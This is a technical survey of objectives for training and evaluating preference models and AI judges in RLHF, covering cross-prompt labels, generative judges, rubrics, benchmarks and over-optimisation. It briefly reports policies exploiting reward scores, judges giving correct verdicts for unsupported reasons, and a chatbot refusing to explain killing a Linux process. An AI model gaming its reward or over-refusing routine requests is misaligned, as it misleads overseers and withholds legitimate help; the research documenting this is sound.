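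In their experiments, preference models trained on comparisons across prompts chose better answers from sets of 500 than models trained on ordinary comparisons. Comparisons across prompts helped most when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and made little difference when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. But the annotator was again a preference model, so its judgements across prompts may partly reflect its own arbitrary constants.

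In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) had people compare responses across prompts. Two annotators agreed on 62% of these comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts and 68.8% for answers from a helpfulness dataset, versus 69% and 70.1% for comparisons within the same prompt. Comparing across prompts was thus somewhat harder, but still feasible.

The labels also contained new information. When two answers had both won or both lost against another answer to their own prompts, human and AI annotators still judged one better 71% of the time. When one answer had won on its own prompt and the other had lost, they preferred the loser 19% of the time and called the two equal 28% of the time. An answer can therefore beat another answer to the same prompt without being good by a wider standard.

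Bansal and colleagues train the policy directly, with a version of DPO that includes the probability of the prompt:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x',y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x',y_l)}\right).$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that the language model writes the prompt and then the answer. When the two prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and the loss is ordinary DPO. When they differ, training can lower the loss by making the winner's prompt more probable, which doesn't improve the answers.

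With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method's win rate against reference answers was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. It used twice as many labels as DPO in those comparisons, but with equal numbers of labels it still led by 4.2 points on summaries. ChatGPT supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to ChatGPT's preferences.

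Some comparisons across prompts make little sense. For example, annotators comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi would be weighing helpfulness against harm. Bansal and colleagues, who give this example, suggest pairing only similar prompts.

A shared scale across prompts might help the policy, although a shared zero point by itself doesn't. Suppose annotators prefer the good answer on prompt 1 to both answers on prompt 2, and prefer both of those to the bad answer on prompt 1. The difference in quality must then be larger on prompt 1. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show this without assumptions about noise. Comparing answers across prompts might therefore help distinguish a medical mistake from a spelling mistake, but neither paper tests this.

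### Scores for unfinished answers

A preference model normally scores an answer only once it is complete. If a long answer gets a low score, the policy gets no direct signal about which part lowered it. The preference model does produce a number after every token, but the pairwise loss uses only the last one, and the others are mostly noise.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains the number after each token to predict the final score. Let $r_k$ be the score after $k$ tokens and $r_K$ the final score. For each answer, the method adds two penalties to the pairwise loss:

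$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-[r_k]\big)^2+0.01\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k-[r_K]\big)^2.$$

The first discourages sudden jumps, and the second pulls every early score towards the final one. Square brackets mark numbers that training holds fixed, so that early scores don't distort the final score. Many answers share a similar beginning but end differently, and the squared error is lowest when the score after that beginning equals the average of their final scores.

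The table shows pairwise accuracy on complete answers and on answers cut off halfway.

| Base model | Complete, pairwise loss | Complete, with penalties | Halfway, pairwise loss | Halfway, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
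| Llama 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on half-finished answers rises a great deal, especially for large models, with almost no change on complete ones. The penalty weights must be chosen carefully, however. In a test with Llama that used only the second penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 reduced accuracy on complete answers from 92.7% to 72.8%. High accuracy on half-finished answers also doesn't prove that the model detects errors as they occur, since an answer's style may be enough to predict the winner.

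One example suggests the scores can locate mistakes. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered on the later, correct numbers. On ProcessBench, which asks models to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9. The best comparable model that also learned only from final results scored 43.2, and a much larger model trained on labels for every step scored 78.3.

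The clearest benefit in reinforcement learning is that training takes less memory and time. PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, needs a *value model* that predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. Developers usually train this model separately, but the new preference model can also serve as the value model. Using it unchanged in this role cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The resulting policies were no better, though. In a test of a version with a small trainable add-on, an AI judge preferred the new policy's answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%. GRPO has no value model, so it wouldn't benefit in this way.

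The predictions are also only approximate, because they are based on how answers continued in the training data, and the way a policy continues an answer changes during training. This shift caused no visible harm in the PPO experiments.

### Updating on the policy's own answers

As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones the preference model was trained on. New human comparisons would help, but they cost money and take time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose SAVE, a method that updates the preference model on the policy's latest answers without new labels.

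SAVE gives the preference model a second output, $V(x)$, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. At each step, the policy writes a group of answers and the preference model scores them. SAVE discards answers whose scores are close to $V(x)$, using a threshold that falls during training, and divides the rest into a set $Y^+$ above $V(x)$ and a set $Y^-$ below it. The preference model then minimises

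$$L=-\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y\in Y^+}\log\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y'\in Y^+}e^{r(x,y')}}-\log\frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{r(x,y)}}.$$

If each set has one answer, the two terms are $-\log\sigma(r^+-V(x))$ and $-\log\sigma(V(x)-r^-)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two answers' scores and $V(x)$ is the predicted average. Each term is the pairwise loss with $V(x)$ in place of the other answer's score. A separate squared error keeps $V(x)$ close to the group's actual average.

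When several answers score above the average, the loss also pulls their scores together. If $V(x)=0$ and two answers score 3 and 1, training lowers the 3 and raises the 1. SAVE therefore helps separate good answers from bad ones but can make excellent answers harder to tell from good ones.

A more basic concern is that the labels come from the preference model's own scores. If the model overrates long answers, SAVE will put them in $Y^+$ and train the model to keep scoring them above average. Wang and colleagues argue that the policy's answers expose the model's weaknesses, and they prove that training the policy tends to increase the preference model's loss, assuming it increases the model's errors. But finding answers the model scores wrongly isn't enough to correct the scores.

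The measured gains are small but fairly consistent. Starting from a strong 3-billion-parameter preference model, the team reports average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Method | Answers from Qwen2.5 3B | Answers from Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Pairwise loss on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers | 76.0% | 76.1% |
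| SAVE, with the group's actual average instead of $V(x)$ | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

More training on existing comparisons, without involving the policy, achieves a good part of the gain. The sharp drop from using the group's actual average instead of $V(x)$ is surprising, because $V(x)$ learns to predict that average. The drop suggests that the method is sensitive to noise in the threshold between good and bad answers.

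The policies improved too. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the larger policy won 51.7% of comparisons after ordinary GRPO, 53.3% when the preference model was updated alongside it, and 54.2% when the team trained a fresh policy with the updated preference model. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 30.2%, 33.5% and 33.9%. The policy scored 31.9% there before any reinforcement learning, so ordinary GRPO lowered its score slightly. AI models judged all the comparisons, and the paper gives no error bars.

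Razin and colleagues also trained preference models on a policy's own answers, but with fresh labels from the true scores. Wang and colleagues didn't test SAVE with such labels, so their experiments can't show how much more a developer would gain by paying for fresh labels.

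## Does a judge that reasons in words need a different objective?

An ordinary preference model has to do all its checking before it outputs a single number. A *generative preference model* first writes an assessment of the answers, noting for example that answer A has an error in its third step, and then gives a verdict or a score. Developers can train it on the same labels as any other preference model, but most use a different objective because text contains no score difference to put into the pairwise loss.

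### From assessment to verdict

The simplest objective treats the verdict as a word to predict, an approach that *CAMEL* (2026) describes. If $z$ is the written assessment and $v^*$ is the labelled verdict, "A" or "B", the loss is

$$L=-\log\pi(v^*\mid x,y_A,y_B,z).$$

This is the loss that Munos and colleagues used for their pairwise model, with an assessment added before the verdict.

Most datasets contain labels but no written assessments, so developers have to generate the assessments with a language model. They can sample several for each pair, keep those that end in the right verdict and train the judge to imitate them. *RM-R1* (2025) instead begins with synthesised examples of good reasoning. In both cases, developers usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes several assessments of a pair and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the label.

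*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM this way. The model reads a prompt and any number of answers, writes the principles it will judge by, criticises the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10. For the imitation stage, the team discarded assessments with the wrong result and cases that the model always got right. On hard cases they sometimes told the model which answer was best, but it then tended to take shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 if it doesn't.

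Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained *J1* without human labels. They built 22,000 pairs in which they knew the better answer in advance. For 17,000 chatbot prompts, a language model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

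### What a reward for the right verdict teaches

Rewarding correct verdicts changes what the model learns about disagreement. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, note that the average reward is simply the probability of giving the labelled verdict. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer A and the model chooses A with probability $q$. Its average reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

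If $p=0.7$, a model that chooses A 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, and one that always chooses A gets 0.70. Apart from the effect of any KL penalty, training therefore pushes the model to give the majority's verdict every time, so a developer can't use how often a fully trained judge chooses A to estimate how many people prefer A. The pairwise loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model predicts 70%.

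DeepSeek-GRM's reward also doesn't depend on the size of the model's scores. Scores of 9 and 2 get the same reward as scores of 6 and 5, so the reward doesn't train the model to give a larger gap when a preference is stronger or more certain.

### Comparisons with scalar models

Liu and colleagues also used the pairwise loss to train a scalar model, which outputs only a number. They started from the same 27-billion-parameter base model and used all the training data that fitted the scalar model's format. In the table, PPE Preference contains people's votes between chatbot answers, PPE Correctness contains right and wrong answers to questions that can be checked, and RMB is another general benchmark.

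| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pairwise loss | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Generative, one assessment | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Generative, best 16 of 32 assessments | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

The last row sums the scores from 16 assessments, which a separate scalar model chose from 32 as the most likely to be right. Even then, the generative model predicted people's votes slightly less well than the scalar model did. It also did worse on PPE Correctness, which is more surprising because written reasoning ought to help most with answers that can be checked.

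In other results, reasoning does help with such answers. The 70-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness, but only 66.3% on PPE Preference. Its base model was larger than that of DeepSeek's scalar model and its data was different, so the comparison isn't controlled. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test on long answers, also reports that generative models do better on mathematical reasoning, though most of the top models overall are scalar.

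Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a more closely matched comparison in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. They trained every model from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same 43,201 prompts. The scalar model used the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends the pairwise loss to rankings. The first column of results is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model's order matches the labels exactly.

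| Model | Held-out data from the training sources | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Scalar layer that reads the assessment | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Same, with a likelihood reward | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

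The scalar model fits familiar data better, but the generative model does better on RM-Bench, where style can mislead. After reinforcement learning, the generative model did worse on PPE Correctness than it had without any training. Each result comes from a single run. The generative model also received all the answers to a prompt together, while the scalar model received one at a time, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

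### The pairwise loss as a reward for reasoning

The last two rows of the table combine both designs. A generator writes an assessment, and a scalar model reads the answers and the assessment and scores each answer. In the fourth row, the generator earns its reward for the scores it writes in the text. In the fifth, which Lee and colleagues call LatentRM, it earns a reward for how well the assessment helps the scalar model predict the label. With two answers, the reward for an assessment $z$ is

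$$R(z)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big).$$

This reward is the pairwise loss with its sign reversed. Suppose three assessments of the same pair lead to score differences of 2, 0.5 and −1. Their rewards are −0.13, −0.47 and −1.31, and subtracting the average gives advantages of 0.51, 0.16 and −0.68. A reward based only on whether the verdict was right would be the same for the first two assessments. The scalar model trains on the ordinary pairwise loss at the same time, so its best prediction for a pair whose labels split 70 to 30 is again 70%.

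Most of the improvement comes from giving the assessment to a scalar layer as input. The likelihood reward adds only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness, and these gains could be noise in a single run.

The team also trained a policy with each model and had an AI judge compare the results. After a correction for length, the LatentRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on scalar scores, 52.0% against the one trained with the model in the fourth row and 51.5% against the one trained with the generative model. The policy trained on scalar scores did worse against the LatentRM policy than the untrained policy did, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the scores.

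### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A model rarely guesses the right answer to a mathematics problem because there are so many possible answers, but a judge choosing between two responses can guess correctly half the time. A judge that finds the real flaw in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest would get 75% of its verdicts right. A third of those correct verdicts would be lucky guesses, and each would earn full reward.

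Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges give flawed reasons for correct verdicts by comparing models' assessments with the reasons annotators had written for HelpSteer3. The reasons were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly prefers one of two accounts of the French Revolution but praises its structure. It calls both accounts accurate, although the rejected one contains historical errors.

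Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for good reasons. Another language model extracts the main points from the judge's assessment and from the annotator's reasons, then measures their overlap with F1, which combines the share of the judge's points that match with the share of the annotator's points that the judge found. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1\le 0.5,\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1>0.5,\end{cases}$$

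where $\lambda$ is at most 1. (An assessment in the wrong format earns −1.) If the annotator made two main points and the judge makes three, one match gives an F1 of 0.4 and no bonus, while two matches give 0.8 and earn it.

The annotator's reasons matter because language models are poor at spotting bad reasons unaided. Across 49 assessments the team had checked, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether an assessment was sound 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% when it compared main points.

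The full training set had 164,000 pairs from many sources, but only HelpSteer3 contained written reasons. The team therefore trained another model to predict the reward from an assessment, and kept updating it as the judge changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with written reasons did worse than giving no bonus, perhaps because the training signals from the two kinds of pair conflicted.

For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven results average 63.4%.) Several scalar models of similar size did better, including one at 68.7%, although they used different base models and data. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

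The effect on a policy was larger. After 100 steps, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge, averaged over four AI judges. It also wrote shorter answers.

### How much should the reasons count?

RM-NLHF still gives a right verdict most of its reward even if none of the reasons match. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, are stricter. Their method, RationaleRM, splits each annotator's reasons into separate points and has the judge list its own, most important first. The reward for a right verdict is

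$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matches}}P_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of human points and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ points that match one of them. If the annotator gave four reasons and the judge's first and third points match, the reward is $(1+\tfrac23)/4=0.42$. A wrong verdict earns 0, and so does a right verdict with no matching reasons.

In the paper's main example, the user wants adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, correctly prefer the second answer. In its assessment, o3 criticizes the first answer for exceeding the limit and never naming the game, and the assessment matches three of the annotator's four reasons. In contrast, o3-mini praises emojis and labels, and its assessment matches none of the annotator's reasons.

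The team compared this reward with one for the verdict alone, keeping everything else the same:

| Test | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Policy on hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Policy on creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

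JudgeBench tests difficult judgements about knowledge and reasoning. The last two rows come from Arena-Hard v2, where the confidence intervals overlap for the hard prompts but not for creative writing.

Training on verdicts alone also made the judge's reasons worse. The share of human-made points that it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, whereas training on reasons raised it to 37%. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of the judge's points that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The reward still has to include the verdict, because when the team rewarded reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

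These are some of the clearest gains from any change of objective so far, but they partly come from extra labels, because the reasons contain information that the verdict leaves out. It is also unclear whose reasons to use. RationaleRM gives a judge no credit for noticing a real flaw that the annotator missed. If annotators want different things, rewarding one person's reasons trains the judge to apply that person's standards. The team's creative-writing test avoids this problem by excluding every case on which annotators disagreed, which reduced it from 350 cases to 207.

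### Do the reasons drive the verdict?

A judge could learn to write what annotators write and still decide on other grounds, such as length. To test for this, Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point changed, then checked whether the judge's assessment changed too. Their training method, DeCert, which rewards well-supported assessments, raised the rate at which a Llama judge updated its assessment of that point from 64.5% to 88.9%. The rate at which it repeated a claim that was no longer true fell from 34.0% to 11.1%.

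This shows that the text responds to evidence but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the text determines the verdict. In LatentRM, when the scores written in the assessment put the answers in the wrong order, the scalar layer often corrected them. This improves accuracy, but in those cases a developer who read only the assessment would see a different verdict from the one used in training.

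### Scoring with a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria that a judge applies one at a time, instead of forming a single overall preference. Developers can write a rubric by hand or have a language model write one for each subject, each prompt or each pair of answers. The judge can also write its own, as DeepSeek-GRM does with its principles.

DeCert uses one rubric per subject, written by a language model. For code and science, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If $d_k$ is 1 when A is better on criterion $k$, −1 when B is better and 0 for a tie, A's overall advantage is

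$$F=\sum_k w_k d_k.$$

The rubric also provides a test of whether an assessment justifies its verdict. Suppose an assessment shows that A is better on correctness and instructions but doesn't mention the other two criteria. Even if B is better on both of those, A still leads by $0.65-0.35=0.30$, so the assessment is enough to support A. An assessment that shows only that A is better on correctness isn't enough, because A could still be behind by 0.20. DeCert combines this test with checks that the claims are true and cover the important differences. It then trains the judge with DPO to prefer better assessments, even when every sampled verdict was right. No annotator has to write reasons. Compared with training on verdicts alone, DeCert raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench.

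A weighted sum has the same weakness as other ordinal labels, because $d_k$ records only which answer is better on each criterion, not by how much. With these weights, an answer that contains a dangerous mistake still wins by 0.20 if it is slightly better on the other three criteria. Sun and colleagues allow for finer scales, but someone then has to decide how much a dangerous mistake should count.

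In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, then apply and weigh those criteria to reach a verdict. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. This may reduce style bias, but it does so because the developers decided in advance that users shouldn't care about these features.

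The reward multiplies the score for a correct verdict by the share of reference differences that the judge found. To keep the judge from listing every possible difference, the reward counts only as many claims as there are reference differences, and each claim can match only one. Without the limit on the number of claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. On human comparisons from HelpSteer3, training on verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 10.8% to 22.5%, while training with the full reward lowered it to 4.6%. A language model wrote the reference differences, so "wrong" partly means different from that model's account.

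To see whether rubrics produce better policies, Chen and colleagues used several preference models to choose training pairs for the same 7-billion-parameter policy, which they then trained with DPO:

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 36.2% |
| ArmoRM, scalar | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Skywork, scalar | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| AI judge | 51.0% | 33.4% |
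| RLCF, checklists | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| RubricRM | 52.9% | 41.3% |
| RightDiff 4B | 53.8% | 41.6% |
| RightDiff 8B | 56.4% | 42.5% |

The best rubric model beats the best scalar model by about one point on each test, but the scores have no error bars. The other rubric and checklist methods don't consistently beat the best scalar model. The models also differ in their data and base models, so we can't tell from the table what the rubric itself contributes.

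A better test is to remove only the criteria. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM without self-written principles, its average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. The quality of the principles also seems to matter. On a set of hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9% when it used principles it had written itself, but rose to 77.8% when it used only those that had already led to the right answer. Selecting principles this way requires knowing the answer. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that good criteria help a judge, but little evidence yet that rubrics train better policies than a strong scalar model does.

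### Position bias and cost

Whitehouse and colleagues tried several ways to make an 8-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, and measured the results on PPE Correctness:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both answers, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
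| Scores one answer at a time | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The last judge learned from the same pairs, with a reward of 1 whenever its two separate scores agreed with the label. Scoring answers separately makes the judge consistent but not noticeably more accurate. It gives the same verdict in either order, so a lucky guess counts as right in both, which makes its result look much better. If we count its ties as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the 58 to 59% that the judge trained on both orders achieves in a single order.

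Rewarding good reasons may also reduce position bias. Sun and colleagues added training pairs of assessments that reached the same verdict but differed in quality. This raised the share of RM-Bench cases that a Llama judge got right in both response orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, although its training data never included the same two responses in both orders.

The extra computation is harder to avoid. J1's pairwise assessments average about 500 tokens. If a policy writes eight answers to each prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 assessments, or about 28,000 tokens. A scalar model would need eight short runs and generate no text. RM-NLHF uses a tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses, which takes at most 15 comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) uses pairwise labels to train a judge that scores one answer at a time, mainly to save this computation. *CAMEL* makes extra reflection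 depend on the model's confidence, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative models. Comparing reasons also made each step of RM-NLHF's training slower, by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for the larger one.

Companies other than NVIDIA have published little about their own practice. NVIDIA's reports describe its switch to a generative model after Nemotron-Cascade. When DeepSeek published its method in April 2025, it listed use in reinforcement learning as future work. Alibaba teams trained policies with their judges from RM-NLHF and RationaleRM, but these were research experiments and don't show how the company trains the models it releases.

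## How can one objective be shown to be better than another?

Papers that propose a new objective usually report pairwise accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with known better and worse answers. Running the benchmark takes minutes and requires no policy training. But developers want a better policy, and a more accurate preference model doesn't always produce one.

### How the benchmarks work

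The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for preference models, in March 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A model gets a point when it scores the chosen answer higher. Many rejected answers have a checkable flaw, such as a bug in a program or a false fact.

If a strong language model wrote the better answers and a weak one wrote the worse ones, a preference model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used GPT-4o to write both answers for all but 284 of its 1,327 prompts. Those 284 are dangerous requests, for which an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers. Each answer comes in three styles, so each prompt gives nine comparisons, split equally into Easy, Normal and Hard. In the Hard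 comparisons, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one.

In one example, a preference model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. In the first tests, leading models averaged about 70% accuracy, and one got only 46.6% of the Hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing.

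*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by comparing each correct answer with three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A model that wins 80% of single comparisons would beat all three wrong answers 51% of the time if its mistakes were independent. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users, so models are less likely to have trained on them.

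One of the benchmark's six parts, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The result depends partly on whether the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap among the scores of the correct ones. Ties is one of the few benchmark tests in which the size of a score difference matters.

The best version of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from July 2025, scores 97.8% on RewardBench, 86.5% on RewardBench 2 and 96.0% on RM-Bench. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench for a generative judge with 27 billion parameters. It compares the judge with a slightly weaker Skywork model, which scores 84.1% and 92.8% respectively. A RewardBench 2 score near 84% has a standard error of about one point from the limited number of prompts alone, so the judge's 0.9-point lead on that benchmark is weak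 evidence that it is better.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Lambert and Calandra (2023) described this problem early on in *The Alignment Ceiling* and called it *objective mismatch*. Developers train the preference model to agree with labels, train the policy to raise the preference model's score, and then evaluate the policy by a third measure. Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing task. The paper argues that the mismatch exists but does not measure how closely progress on the three is linked.

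In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine popular preference models, all of which had high RewardBench scores. Each preference model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the winner of a training pair, an answer with a randomly chosen rank became the loser, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies and three unmodified models.

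The policies' ratings correlated positively (0.77) with the preference models' accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes, but negatively with the preference models' RewardBench scores. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error.

With only nine preference models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared many measures, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. All nine models scored well on RewardBench, which left little variation to predict from, so the negative result for RewardBench is less surprising. Frick and colleagues also used a training method that depends only on the order of the scores, so a preference model with more meaningful score differences couldn't have benefited from them.

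In tests by Malik and colleagues, benchmark accuracy was a good predictor of how well a preference model picks the best of several answers, but a poor predictor of how well it works for training a policy. They had 113 preference models pick the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They then used 17 preference models to train an early version of Tulu, Ai2's language model, with PPO. It scored 54.1 before this training. The table shows four of the 17 preference models.

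| Preference model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, lowest score with normal labels | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct, highest score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A terrible preference model ruins the policy, but the nine Tulu-based models with normal labels and matching training prompts all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, the correlation between policy scores and RewardBench 2 scores is about −0.26. The Llama-based model had the best benchmark score but barely improved the policy, apparently because it started from a different chatbot. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, which may hide some differences, because a policy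 that peaks early and then deteriorates can score as well as one that keeps improving.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 preference models. They ran each combination three times and treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. The correlation between a preference model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

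Their explanation is that some ranking errors hardly affect training. Reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average, so swapping the order of two answers below that average does little harm. Errors about answers the policy almost never gives also matter little.

An error in the preference model's scores can even help training. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out giving the mediocre answer far more often than the excellent one. If trained on the true values, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer nearly every time, and it can then take very long to switch to the excellent one. A preference model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this delay, because only the excellent answer is rewarded.

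Shang and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct if

$$r(x,y_l)<\max\big\{r(x,y_w),\,\bar r(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers. It usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

Benchmark accuracy can fail to predict training results for generative judges too. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the same policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, even though its score from the judge kept rising.

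### Over-optimisation

A policy *over-optimises* a preference model when its score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Tracking this with human labels would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter preference model, the *gold model*, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.

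In the main experiment, the team kept the training data and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy fixed and varied only the size of the learned preference model. They optimised against each one in two ways, by PPO without a KL penalty and by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

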